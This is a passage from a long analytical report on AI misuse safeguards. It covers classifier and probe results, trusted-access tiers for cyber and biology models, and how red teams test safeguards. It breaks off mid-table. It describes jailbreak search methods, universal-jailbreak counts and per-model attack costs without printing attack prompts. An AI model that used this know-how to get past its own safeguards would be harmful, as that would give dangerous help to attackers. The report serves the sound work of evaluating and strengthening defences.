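The saving in computing is large and clear. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts of vulnerabilities are small. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities. If these turn up at random, a system no better than the first would still have roughly a 12% chance of showing one or none.

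The results also depend on who attacks the system. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Such experts may also find one for the final system.

Refusals have fallen by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. That figure compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with an earlier rate of 0.38%. The rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Anthropic measured the 0.05% over a month in a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it.

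### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that attackers' requests are hard to distinguish because they resemble defenders' requests and, to some extent, ordinary programming requests. When they set the threshold for flagging a request, they counted a false alarm on everyday traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless security question as less than half as bad as a missed attack.

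Their main difficulty was detecting dangerous requests in long texts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several codebases, and a dangerous request may take up only a few lines. If a probe averages its scores over the whole text, those lines barely change the result. The team's new probes either average scores over ten-token stretches and keep the highest average, or use only the highest-scoring tokens. The team could train these probes on short texts and still detect attacks in long ones. Training on long texts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

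The table compares the simple probe, the new probe the team chose for further work, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier with written instructions. The first three rows show the share of attacks missed, and the last shows false positives.

| | Simple probe | New probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in very long texts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
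| Requests disguised by another model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The new probe solved the problem of length, but it still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks and over 40% of the disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a slightly lower overall error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the difference in error may be due to chance.

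Anthropic's cascade passes every alarm from the probe to a second classifier. Google's uses the probe's score alone when it is very low or very high, and runs the larger model only for scores in between. This saves computing but lets the probe flag a request on its own. Anthropic's system also monitors the answer, which gives it a second chance to catch the danger when a vague request leads to a dangerous answer. The Google study covers only the request.

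Google's much higher miss rates suggest that results for biological and chemical weapons may not carry over to cyberattacks. Google's probes aren't necessarily worse, because the subjects, attacks and thresholds all differed.

### Why most flags are false

A refusal rate of 0.05% is low, but harmful requests are probably much rarer. Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifiers flag 5,000, or 0.05%, including 95 of the harmful ones.

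| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,905 | 9,994,995 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,000 flags, or about 2%, are correct, even though the classifiers in this example catch 95% of the harmful exchanges and block fewer than one in 2,000 of the harmless ones. If only ten of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct.

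A company that closed an account after a single flag would therefore punish about 50 innocent users for every guilty one. A flag is a better reason to block one answer or use a fallback than to accuse someone. Human reviewers could examine the 5,000 flags, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that human review is slow, hard to expand and intrusive for users. The refusal rate on real traffic is also a poor measure of safety, because a system that missed all 100 harmful exchanges could have almost the same rate.

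### Looking at the whole account

Account-level monitoring uses a person's record over days or weeks, so it can be slower and more thorough than a check that has to finish while the user waits. Repeated flags are also stronger evidence than a single one. If harmless users each send 200 requests a month, and each request has an independent 0.05% chance of a false flag, about one user in 6,500 will get three or more flags in a month. If the classifiers catch half of dangerous questions, someone who asks 20 will get about ten flags. After its public challenge, Anthropic suggested that it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and update the classifiers if it found a weakness.

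In practice, however, false flags are not independent. A toxicologist who asks similar questions every day may set off the same classifier repeatedly, so a person still needs to review what the user of a frequently flagged account is doing.

The second benefit is that reviewing an account might reveal a single project behind requests that raised no flag. A person might ask about equipment on Monday, a harmless relative of a pathogen on Wednesday and a storage problem the following week. Each question could come from a student, and an exchange classifier that reads only the current conversation cannot connect them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that stored logs also help developers find patterns that real-time detection missed.

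Such a review comes too late to prevent the first harmful answers. It can still interrupt a weapons project that takes months, but it is much less useful against a cyberattack that takes hours. It also requires the company to keep people's conversations, which may include medical questions or unpublished research, and some customers will not accept that. An attacker can also divide the work among several accounts, a weakness that the Forum notes for classifiers too. The company can link those accounts only if it has some way of knowing who is behind them.

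## Who is given the full capability, and on what conditions?

A developer that knows who is asking can give a bank's security team capabilities that it blocks for the public. By late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reserved some of their strongest capabilities for selected users. Anthropic began by choosing a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI invited thousands of people and teams to verify their identities. Defenders with this access have found and fixed serious flaws in widely used software. But the companies mostly decide for themselves whom to trust, and their checks are much better at confirming who someone is than what they intend to do.

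### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts how the company switched in May to a staged release of larger and larger versions. OpenAI's policy team reviewed the decision in a report six months after the announcement, and the company released the full model in November. By then the feared harms had not appeared, probably in part because people could already get similar models elsewhere.

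Some researchers thought the caution wise, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, argued that releasing the model in stages achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a useful precedent. The absence of a wave of machine-written fake news doesn't settle the argument, because it could mean either that the delay worked or that the model was never dangerous.

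For the next seven years, developers generally tested a model, added safeguards and released it.

### Why withholding returned

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was too good at breaking into software. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, produced two in several hundred attempts.

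This was much stronger evidence than OpenAI had offered in 2019, although most of it came from Anthropic. Some outsiders had noticed the same trend. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said that AI-generated security reports had changed abruptly after months of being obviously wrong or low quality.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders through Project Glasswing. The eleven partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 more organisations got access so they could scan and secure critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It planned to test the necessary safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing models of this class widely. In June it released Fable 5 with classifiers.

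Huyen's objection to the GPT-2 decision also applies here, because competitors were close behind. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finalising an advanced cybersecurity product for a small set of partners. But a short delay is more useful in cybersecurity than it was for fake news. Once a defender has repaired a flaw, an attacker who later gets an equally good model cannot exploit that flaw in the repaired software.

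### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic now offers one underlying model at two levels of restriction, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, according to TechSpot. Anyone can pay for Fable, which blocks some high-risk work in cybersecurity and science. Mythos has fewer of these restrictions, and Anthropic reserves it for approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations in its trusted-access programme. Glasswing partners could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in June, ITPro reports. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was coordinating with the US government to admit more US and foreign partners, according to tbreak.

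### OpenAI's tiers for cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. In April, it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned to refuse fewer security tasks and to analyse programs without their source code. The programme is now part of a product line called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for advanced work such as authorised attacks on a client's systems.

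OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with an example. A user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw. The ordinary model refuses, but with trusted access it writes the demonstration. When the user asks to run it against a live server, the trusted-access version refuses, but GPT‑5.5‑Cyber builds the attack. The request includes no proof that the user owns the server, so at this level OpenAI relies heavily on having chosen the right user.

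The Blue tier, as OpenAI introduced it in August, switched off the classifiers around the model but left the model's own refusals in place. The Red tier also provides models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how the tiers compared on requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed this test to show what Red adds, so the results provide little evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defensive work.

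When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, it limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and said that Blue users would get access later. By the end of November, according to OpenAI, Blue reduced Astra's refusals only for users whose organisations also had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk.

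Even Red organisations need separate approval to use OpenAI's model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes, which was introduced in November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse.

In biology, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models for research on drugs, genes and proteins. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) limited access to organisations that do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. Only US companies could apply in April, but OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. The programme now has a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work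 and a Research tier for frontier biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery users get the older model and stricter monitoring, presumably because they have passed less review.

The table shows the main tiers as of November 2026 for OpenAI and as of the release of Mythos 5.1 in September for Anthropic.

| Access | Who qualifies | What the company checks | What it unlocks | What stays blocked |
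|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations, at first only in the US | Approval under the trusted-access programme | The model behind Fable 5.1, with fewer restrictions | Some of Fable's restrictions remain |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments doing defensive work | Identity, account security, intended use | Fewer refusals on models up to GPT-6 Sol | The special cyber models, and Astra's advanced cyber work unless the organisation also has Red |
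| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Business identity, suitability, secure company login | Fewer refusals on Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber | Some higher-risk requests, and GPT-6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations with separate approval | As for Red, plus the network addresses requests come from | OpenAI's specialised model for finding and fixing flaws | Some high-risk activity |
| Rosalind Discovery | Eligible research organisations | Organisation, research, intended use | Literature review, data analysis, experiment planning | The Research models, and use by outsiders |
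| Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | As for Discovery, plus the further review | Models for frontier biology | Use by outsiders or in products for customers |

Google took a similar step on 30 September, when it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

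### How a company checks its users

Persona, a verification company, checks the identity of individuals who apply to OpenAI's cyber programme. The check includes a government ID and signals such as the condition of the person's device, according to Biometric Update. Since 1 September 2026, individuals have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a physical device, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Members who don't comply lose the special access but keep ChatGPT.

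OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a longer procedure for organisations. A company fills in a form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then judges whether the company is eligible and suitable. Access is off by default, so the company's administrator has to enable it for particular employees or projects. For Red, staff must log in through the company's own system. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from approved network addresses, so a stolen key alone may not be enough to use the model.

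OpenAI finds it harder to verify what applicants will use the access for. Applicants describe the work they want to do and agree to test only systems that they own or have permission to test. They are not allowed to pass their access on to customers. OpenAI can monitor their use, but a consultant hired to break into a client's network would send much the same requests as an intruder.

Users need a way to appeal when a company withdraws their access by mistake. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reports losing Blue access after more than a month because of a fault that OpenAI's support staff acknowledged. The user reapplied, as instructed, and the system rejected them as ineligible. Support staff said they could neither change that decision nor restore the earlier one. This is one person's account, but such an error could badly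 hurt a security team in the middle of an investigation.

### Monitoring and customers' privacy

Many businesses send models material they have a duty to protect, such as legal advice or reports on drug safety. They often insist on zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store their conversations. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic changed its terms for these customers and began keeping their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. Its consumer plans were unaffected because it already stored consumer conversations.

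Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives two reasons for storing records. Without them, Anthropic could not connect misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Thieves had also used business customers' credentials, and such theft is hard to detect unless Anthropic can compare an account's activity with what is normal for it.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the rule in September after customers objected that it made the models difficult to use with sensitive information. Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets the customer store the records in its own cloud account under its encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials or of attempts to develop cyber or biological attacks. They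 send any warning to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

The design suits a bank that wants to catch a thief or a rogue employee. It would work less well if the customer were the attacker, since the attacker's own staff would receive the warnings. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention, so for those customers Anthropic gave up the stored records it had said were required for effective detection.

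OpenAI has faced the same conflict. In April it warned that users of its more permissive cyber models might not get zero retention, especially if they reached the models through another company's platform, where OpenAI knows less about the user. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a policy similar to Anthropic's a month before Anthropic did.

### When are limits on capabilities justified?

Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, divide misuse into three stages, in which someone obtains a dangerous capability, uses it to cause harm, and then faces the consequences. A developer can intervene at the start by refusing to generate sexual deepfakes, a social network can later stop people from sharing them, and a court can punish the person who made them. Early interventions tend to block more legitimate use because they also affect people who would never have caused harm,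 so Anderljung and Hazell prefer later ones when they work.

"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" argues that limits on capabilities are most warranted when some or all of three conditions hold: the possible harm is especially severe, other measures would not be enough on their own, and the developer can restrict the capability without affecting many legitimate users. Biological weapons easily meet the first two conditions, since an epidemic may be impossible to contain and punishment comes too late for its victims. Cybersecurity meets the second condition less clearly, because people can reduce the harm by patching software, and they increasingly want the same models for that work. Tiered access helps meet the third condition in both fields, because approved users keep the capability.

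The strongest argument for restricting cyberattack capabilities is that it gives defenders a head start. OpenAI describes a narrowing window in which defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. That window may last only months, because open-weight models follow closely behind closed ones. A head start helps less in biology, because laboratories cannot immunize a population as easily as developers can distribute a software update.

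### Who should decide whom to trust?

A week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to increasingly automate them. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive approach. But by November, OpenAI was approving organisations one by one for its most permissive models. It considers, among other factors, how much an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity community, which leaves much to OpenAI's judgement.

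OpenAI also has a commercial interest in who gets access. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI says that buying a product does not guarantee access, but a company that both sells access and decides who deserves it has some reason to favour large customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's safety framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it, so the framework offers little protection against such favouritism.

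Small defenders can easily miss out. Individuals cannot apply for Red, even though some find important flaws. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security. He used Blue and GPT-5.6 Sol to find, in two hours, a flaw that could have let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. The developers fixed the flaw after he reported it.

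Justicz says he joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driver's licence. A programme limited to a few dozen large organisations would have excluded him, but a criminal with a genuine licence could perhaps have joined Blue just as easily and kept the flaw secret. Justicz complained that OpenAI had since made Blue less useful for finding flaws. That change may hinder criminals, but other security professionals told reporters that tight limits put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

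OpenAI's main measure for widening access is a promised $1 billion in subsidies over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that OpenAI also works with security vendors that build its cyber models into products for other organisations. Both measures should help small institutions, but they do less for an independent researcher who needs direct access to the strongest model.

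Foreign researchers face further limits. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only in the United States, and OpenAI's plan for academic biology laboratories covers only US universities. However, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the company has given access to NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry. These bodies serve US allies or countries the United States supports, so a hospital elsewhere might run the same vulnerable software without comparable help.

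Verification also fails if someone else takes over a trusted account. The Verge Today reports that at least a few unauthorised parties got access to Mythos despite Anthropic's restrictions. Security keys and approved network addresses make such intrusions harder, but they don't stop a trusted employee from misusing the model.

Governments could take over some of these decisions. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that in serious enough cases governments might require developers to control access to a model instead of publishing its weights. A public authority could set common criteria and hear appeals, which would answer part of the complaint about private companies. But it would probably favour its own country's defenders, and it might take months to approve an applicant when the head start lasts only months.

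### Have defenders used the head start?

Defenders have found and repaired many flaws with these models, though most of the figures come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that AI models and human experts reviewed 65 open-source projects, identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. About three-quarters of the issues therefore had no accepted patch, though some of these may have been duplicates or false alarms, and others may still have been awaiting attention. Fernholz writes that defenders can feel that AI companies have given them more work than they have the resources to handle.

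OpenAI also spent $1.2 million using GPT-6 Cyber to search the Linux kernel for vulnerabilities. Press reports of the outcome differ. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported that the model developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, all since patched, while TechCrunch described patches prepared for 948 "potential issues". The result would be much weaker if TechCrunch's description is right, because a potential issue may turn out to be harmless.

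Findings that outsiders have checked are more convincing. ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects EU institutions, reviewed 27 software projects using several AI models, including OpenAI's. Maintainers assessed 88 possible issues from the review and confirmed 95% as genuine. ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have published fixes. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. It tested the flaws on real devices, and MikroTik released fixes.

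OpenAI chose these examples, so they don't show how often its users found nothing useful. A published fix also protects only the operators who install it. Nobody has reported how many attacks the fixes prevented or how many of the flaws attackers had already found.

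## How are safeguards tested before release?

Developers test safeguards by having people and programs attack them, and they measure how often the attacks succeed and how much time or money each success takes. The strength of safeguards differs greatly between companies. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI reported hundreds of universal jailbreaks for leading models from Google and xAI, but none for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a failed attack shows only that one way of searching for weaknesses didn't work. Estimating risk from these results requires further assumptions, some of them shaky.

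### Testing the safeguards as well as the model

Capability tests measure how much dangerous help a model could give, so testers try to remove refusals and other obstacles. Safeguard tests leave those obstacles in place and measure how much of that help an attacker can still get. A model may have enough virology knowledge to cross a capability threshold and still give an attacker nothing useful if its filters are good.

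The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests both models and safeguards, published a five-step plan for evaluating safeguards in 2025, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the plan to an imaginary company. The company first states whom the safeguards have to stop, and from doing what. It then describes the safeguards, tests them before and after release, and finally argues from the evidence that they are good enough. The first step matters because a test result means little until the company has specified which attackers it is worried about.

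### Who attacks, and what counts as success

Testers need a list of dangerous requests and a way to grade the answers. At the imaginary company, specialists write requests that cover a particular route to harm. Each answer gets a grade from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unguarded model gives).

Test requests are hard to word because an attacker can often leave out the malicious purpose. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, give the example of someone who wants a gun to shoot a crowd but only asks how to get a gun. For half of their test requests, they therefore chose technical content that was harmful whatever the stated purpose.

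The testers should be at least as capable as the people the safeguards have to stop. The company Clymer and colleagues describe hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. None of them owns shares in the company, because shareholders would gain from a release. They can use whatever a real attacker could, including the internet, other AI models and a budget for buying jailbreaks on the black market. They can also start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs answers to particular questions.

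Testers who already know the right answers can immediately see where the model has gone wrong, so they succeed sooner than a real attacker would. Withholding the answers and penalising wrong submissions is more realistic, because a failed experiment sets a real attacker back. The imaginary company withholds the answers but lets testers submit attempts without penalty, up to once every five minutes, because it wants any error in the test to overstate the danger.

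Each tester's results form a curve of harmful requests answered against hours spent. This is more useful than a pass or fail because it distinguishes a system whose safeguards fail after 20 minutes from one whose safeguards last 200 hours.

### Suites, experts, bounties and governments

Automated suites run the same attacks on many models, so they are useful for comparing them. Scale AI's *Fortress* contains over 1,000 expert-written adversarial prompts on subjects such as mass-casualty weapons and terrorism. Each has a harmless counterpart, so the suite also measures how often a model refuses legitimate questions. Scale AI keeps about half of the prompts private because developers could otherwise train on them. However, the prompts are fixed, so the suite doesn't adapt an attack after it fails, as a person would.

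Gray Swan (2026), the security company that makes the Cygnet models, launched a public tracker in December with 17 benchmarks, including one on chemical and biological risks. The company also tests models privately for AI laboratories. It says it pays for the public tests itself and fully controls what it publishes. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's Nemotron model nevertheless did worst on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, with a failure rate of 94.3%. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which a test with one attempt per request would miss.

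In expert red teaming, specialists try to break the safeguards. They report results in hours of work, such as the 1,700 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's 2026 classifiers. Hours are easier than percentages to compare with how long a real attacker would keep trying. But experts are expensive, and the members of a small group may all miss the same weaknesses.

A bug bounty, which pays anyone who reports a working jailbreak, reaches a more varied group of people and can continue after release. If no reports arrive, the company can't tell whether the safeguards held or hardly anyone tried to break them. Someone who finds a jailbreak may also prefer to sell it elsewhere, so the company described by Clymer and colleagues buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever a novice could afford them.

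Companies also need to decide which jailbreak reports are urgent. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which the Frontier Model Forum published in November 2026. The scale grades each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four things: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic would get 0 for added capability, because criminals already sell that service. The drawback is that grades fall as other tools, including poorly guarded models, improve. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the scale before then.

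Government institutes have no product to sell, and they may know more than companies do about real attackers. The UK institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Clymer and colleagues cite the institutes' work as evidence that models of the time were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks. But government testers don't necessarily have power over a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to make CAISI's tests mandatory in the United States. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish its tests on time.

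### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI tested the flagship models of four companies in June and July 2026 through the companies' paid developer APIs. It used 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. They combined the components at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it got harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in a domain. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried all 72.

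The table shows the number of universal jailbreaks, the estimated cost to an attacker of finding one, and the share of technical requests made without a jailbreak that each company's system blocked before the model could answer.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found among 1,000 random attacks | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Found among 500 expert attacks | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
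| Cost, chemical | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | $307 | $102 |
| Cost, biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cost, radiological and nuclear | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | $393 | $136 |
| Cost, explosives | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | $316 | $164 |
| Cost, cyber | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | $581 | $206 |
| Blocked outright, biological | 100% | 80.6% | 97.2% | 80.6% |
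| Blocked outright, cyber | 100% | 80.6% | 0% | 0% |

The team submitted each of the 180 technical requests ten times without a jailbreak. Grok gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable to none.

Biology was the only domain in which all four models withstood the red-teamer's attacks. Google and xAI blocked most biological requests before the model answered, but no cyber requests, which suggests that they had built strong filters for biology first. Grok's recent history fits this explanation. The red-teamer found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none on Grok 4.5, while the other four domains did not improve. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's system blocked under 3% of the technical chemistry requests before the model answered, and the team still found no universal jailbreak for chemistry.

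The zeros in biology may also be partly due to the grading, which makes them less certain than they look. A response counted as harmful only if three automated graders agreed. When checked against human judgement, the graders missed 20 of 60 harmful biology answers. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would get credit for only about 67% of them, which is below the 75% bar. Grading is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the graders also missed 27% of harmful answers about explosives, and the team still found many universal jailbreaks there.

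### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues calculate two different costs. The simpler one divides what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The costs in the table are estimates for an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak and stops on finding it:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

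The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and tests the promising ones on 103 in total, which is enough to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, an attack that works 75% of the time from one that works 85%. If a tenth of candidates pass the short test, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal and an attempt costs 20 cents, the search costs about 50 × 17.5 × $0.20 = $175. The estimate is higher if the successful attacks are all variations on one idea, because the attacker then has to find that idea instead of any of several.

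The estimate depends heavily on how the attacker spends money. An attacker who skipped the short test would pay $954 instead of $206 to break Grok's cyber safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives $24 for the same safeguards, apparently the average spending per jailbreak. The models ranked in the same order under all the settings the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar figures. All of these costs apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

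### What the leaderboard leaves out

The team sent only chat messages, with at most a scripted follow-up. They excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses, and they didn't test models acting as agents with software tools. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct.

The ranking doesn't count harmless requests that a model refuses, so a company could rank first by blocking far too much. Fable's system blocked all the plain test requests, but these were all harmful, so the result doesn't show how the system would treat a legitimate question from a virologist.

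FAR.AI worked with OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks, to test and improve GPT-5's safeguards, according to its post *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. The difference between no universal jailbreaks and several hundred is too large for a little favouritism to explain, but outsiders can't fully repeat the test. FAR.AI shares the complete report only with governments, developers and established researchers, which is a sensible precaution because the report contains working attacks.

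### A minimal standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. A developer meets it if no known or easily found attack built from the listed components can reliably get harmful help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend testing attacks in combination and using several layers of defence, including filters on requests and answers, probes, and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

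Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already stop with publicly described methods, so its developer can't claim the problem is unsolved, but a passing model may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the list. The standard could help governments buy AI services by giving them a common test, since companies have mostly compared each model with their own previous one. It would also need to limit false positives, or companies would have a reason to block harmless requests.

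### What a failed attack proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When no attempt succeeds, this upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. At $10 an attempt, an attacker using the same approach should expect to spend at least about $1,000 per success.

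The $14,200 figure comes from this kind of reasoning. It is the same for all four models wherever FAR.AI found nothing, so it mainly reflects how long the team searched and can't show whether Fable is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same rule applies to human effort. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate, 1,736 hours without finding one is compatible with a true average of one every 580 hours or so.

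The attempts also have to be independent, because three hundred versions of one idea may amount to little more than a single attempt. All of FAR.AI's attacks drew on the same 67 components.

Above all, the bound doesn't apply to attacks chosen more skillfully than at random. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those the experienced red-teamer chose. On Grok, the shares were 6.3% and 77%. A bound from random attempts could therefore be badly wrong for an attacker who knows what tends to work. The red-teamer's 500 attacks on Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol also failed, which is stronger evidence than the random failures. But the red-teamer didn't tailor those attacks to either model, as someone determined to break one particular system would.

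A low success rate is also less comforting once a product has millions of users. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one. Whoever finds one can publish it for everyone else.

### Why the layers don't simply multiply

Testing each safeguard layer separately and multiplying the miss rates gives the correct combined rate only if the layers fail independently. Even a small overlap can make the estimate far too low. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If 1% of all attacks get past all three layers because of a shared weakness, and the layers' other misses are independent, the combined miss rate is about 1.07%. That is more than ten times the 0.1% that multiplication gives, and nearly all of it comes from the shared weakness.

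| Attacks that defeat all three layers for a shared reason | Missed by each layer | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
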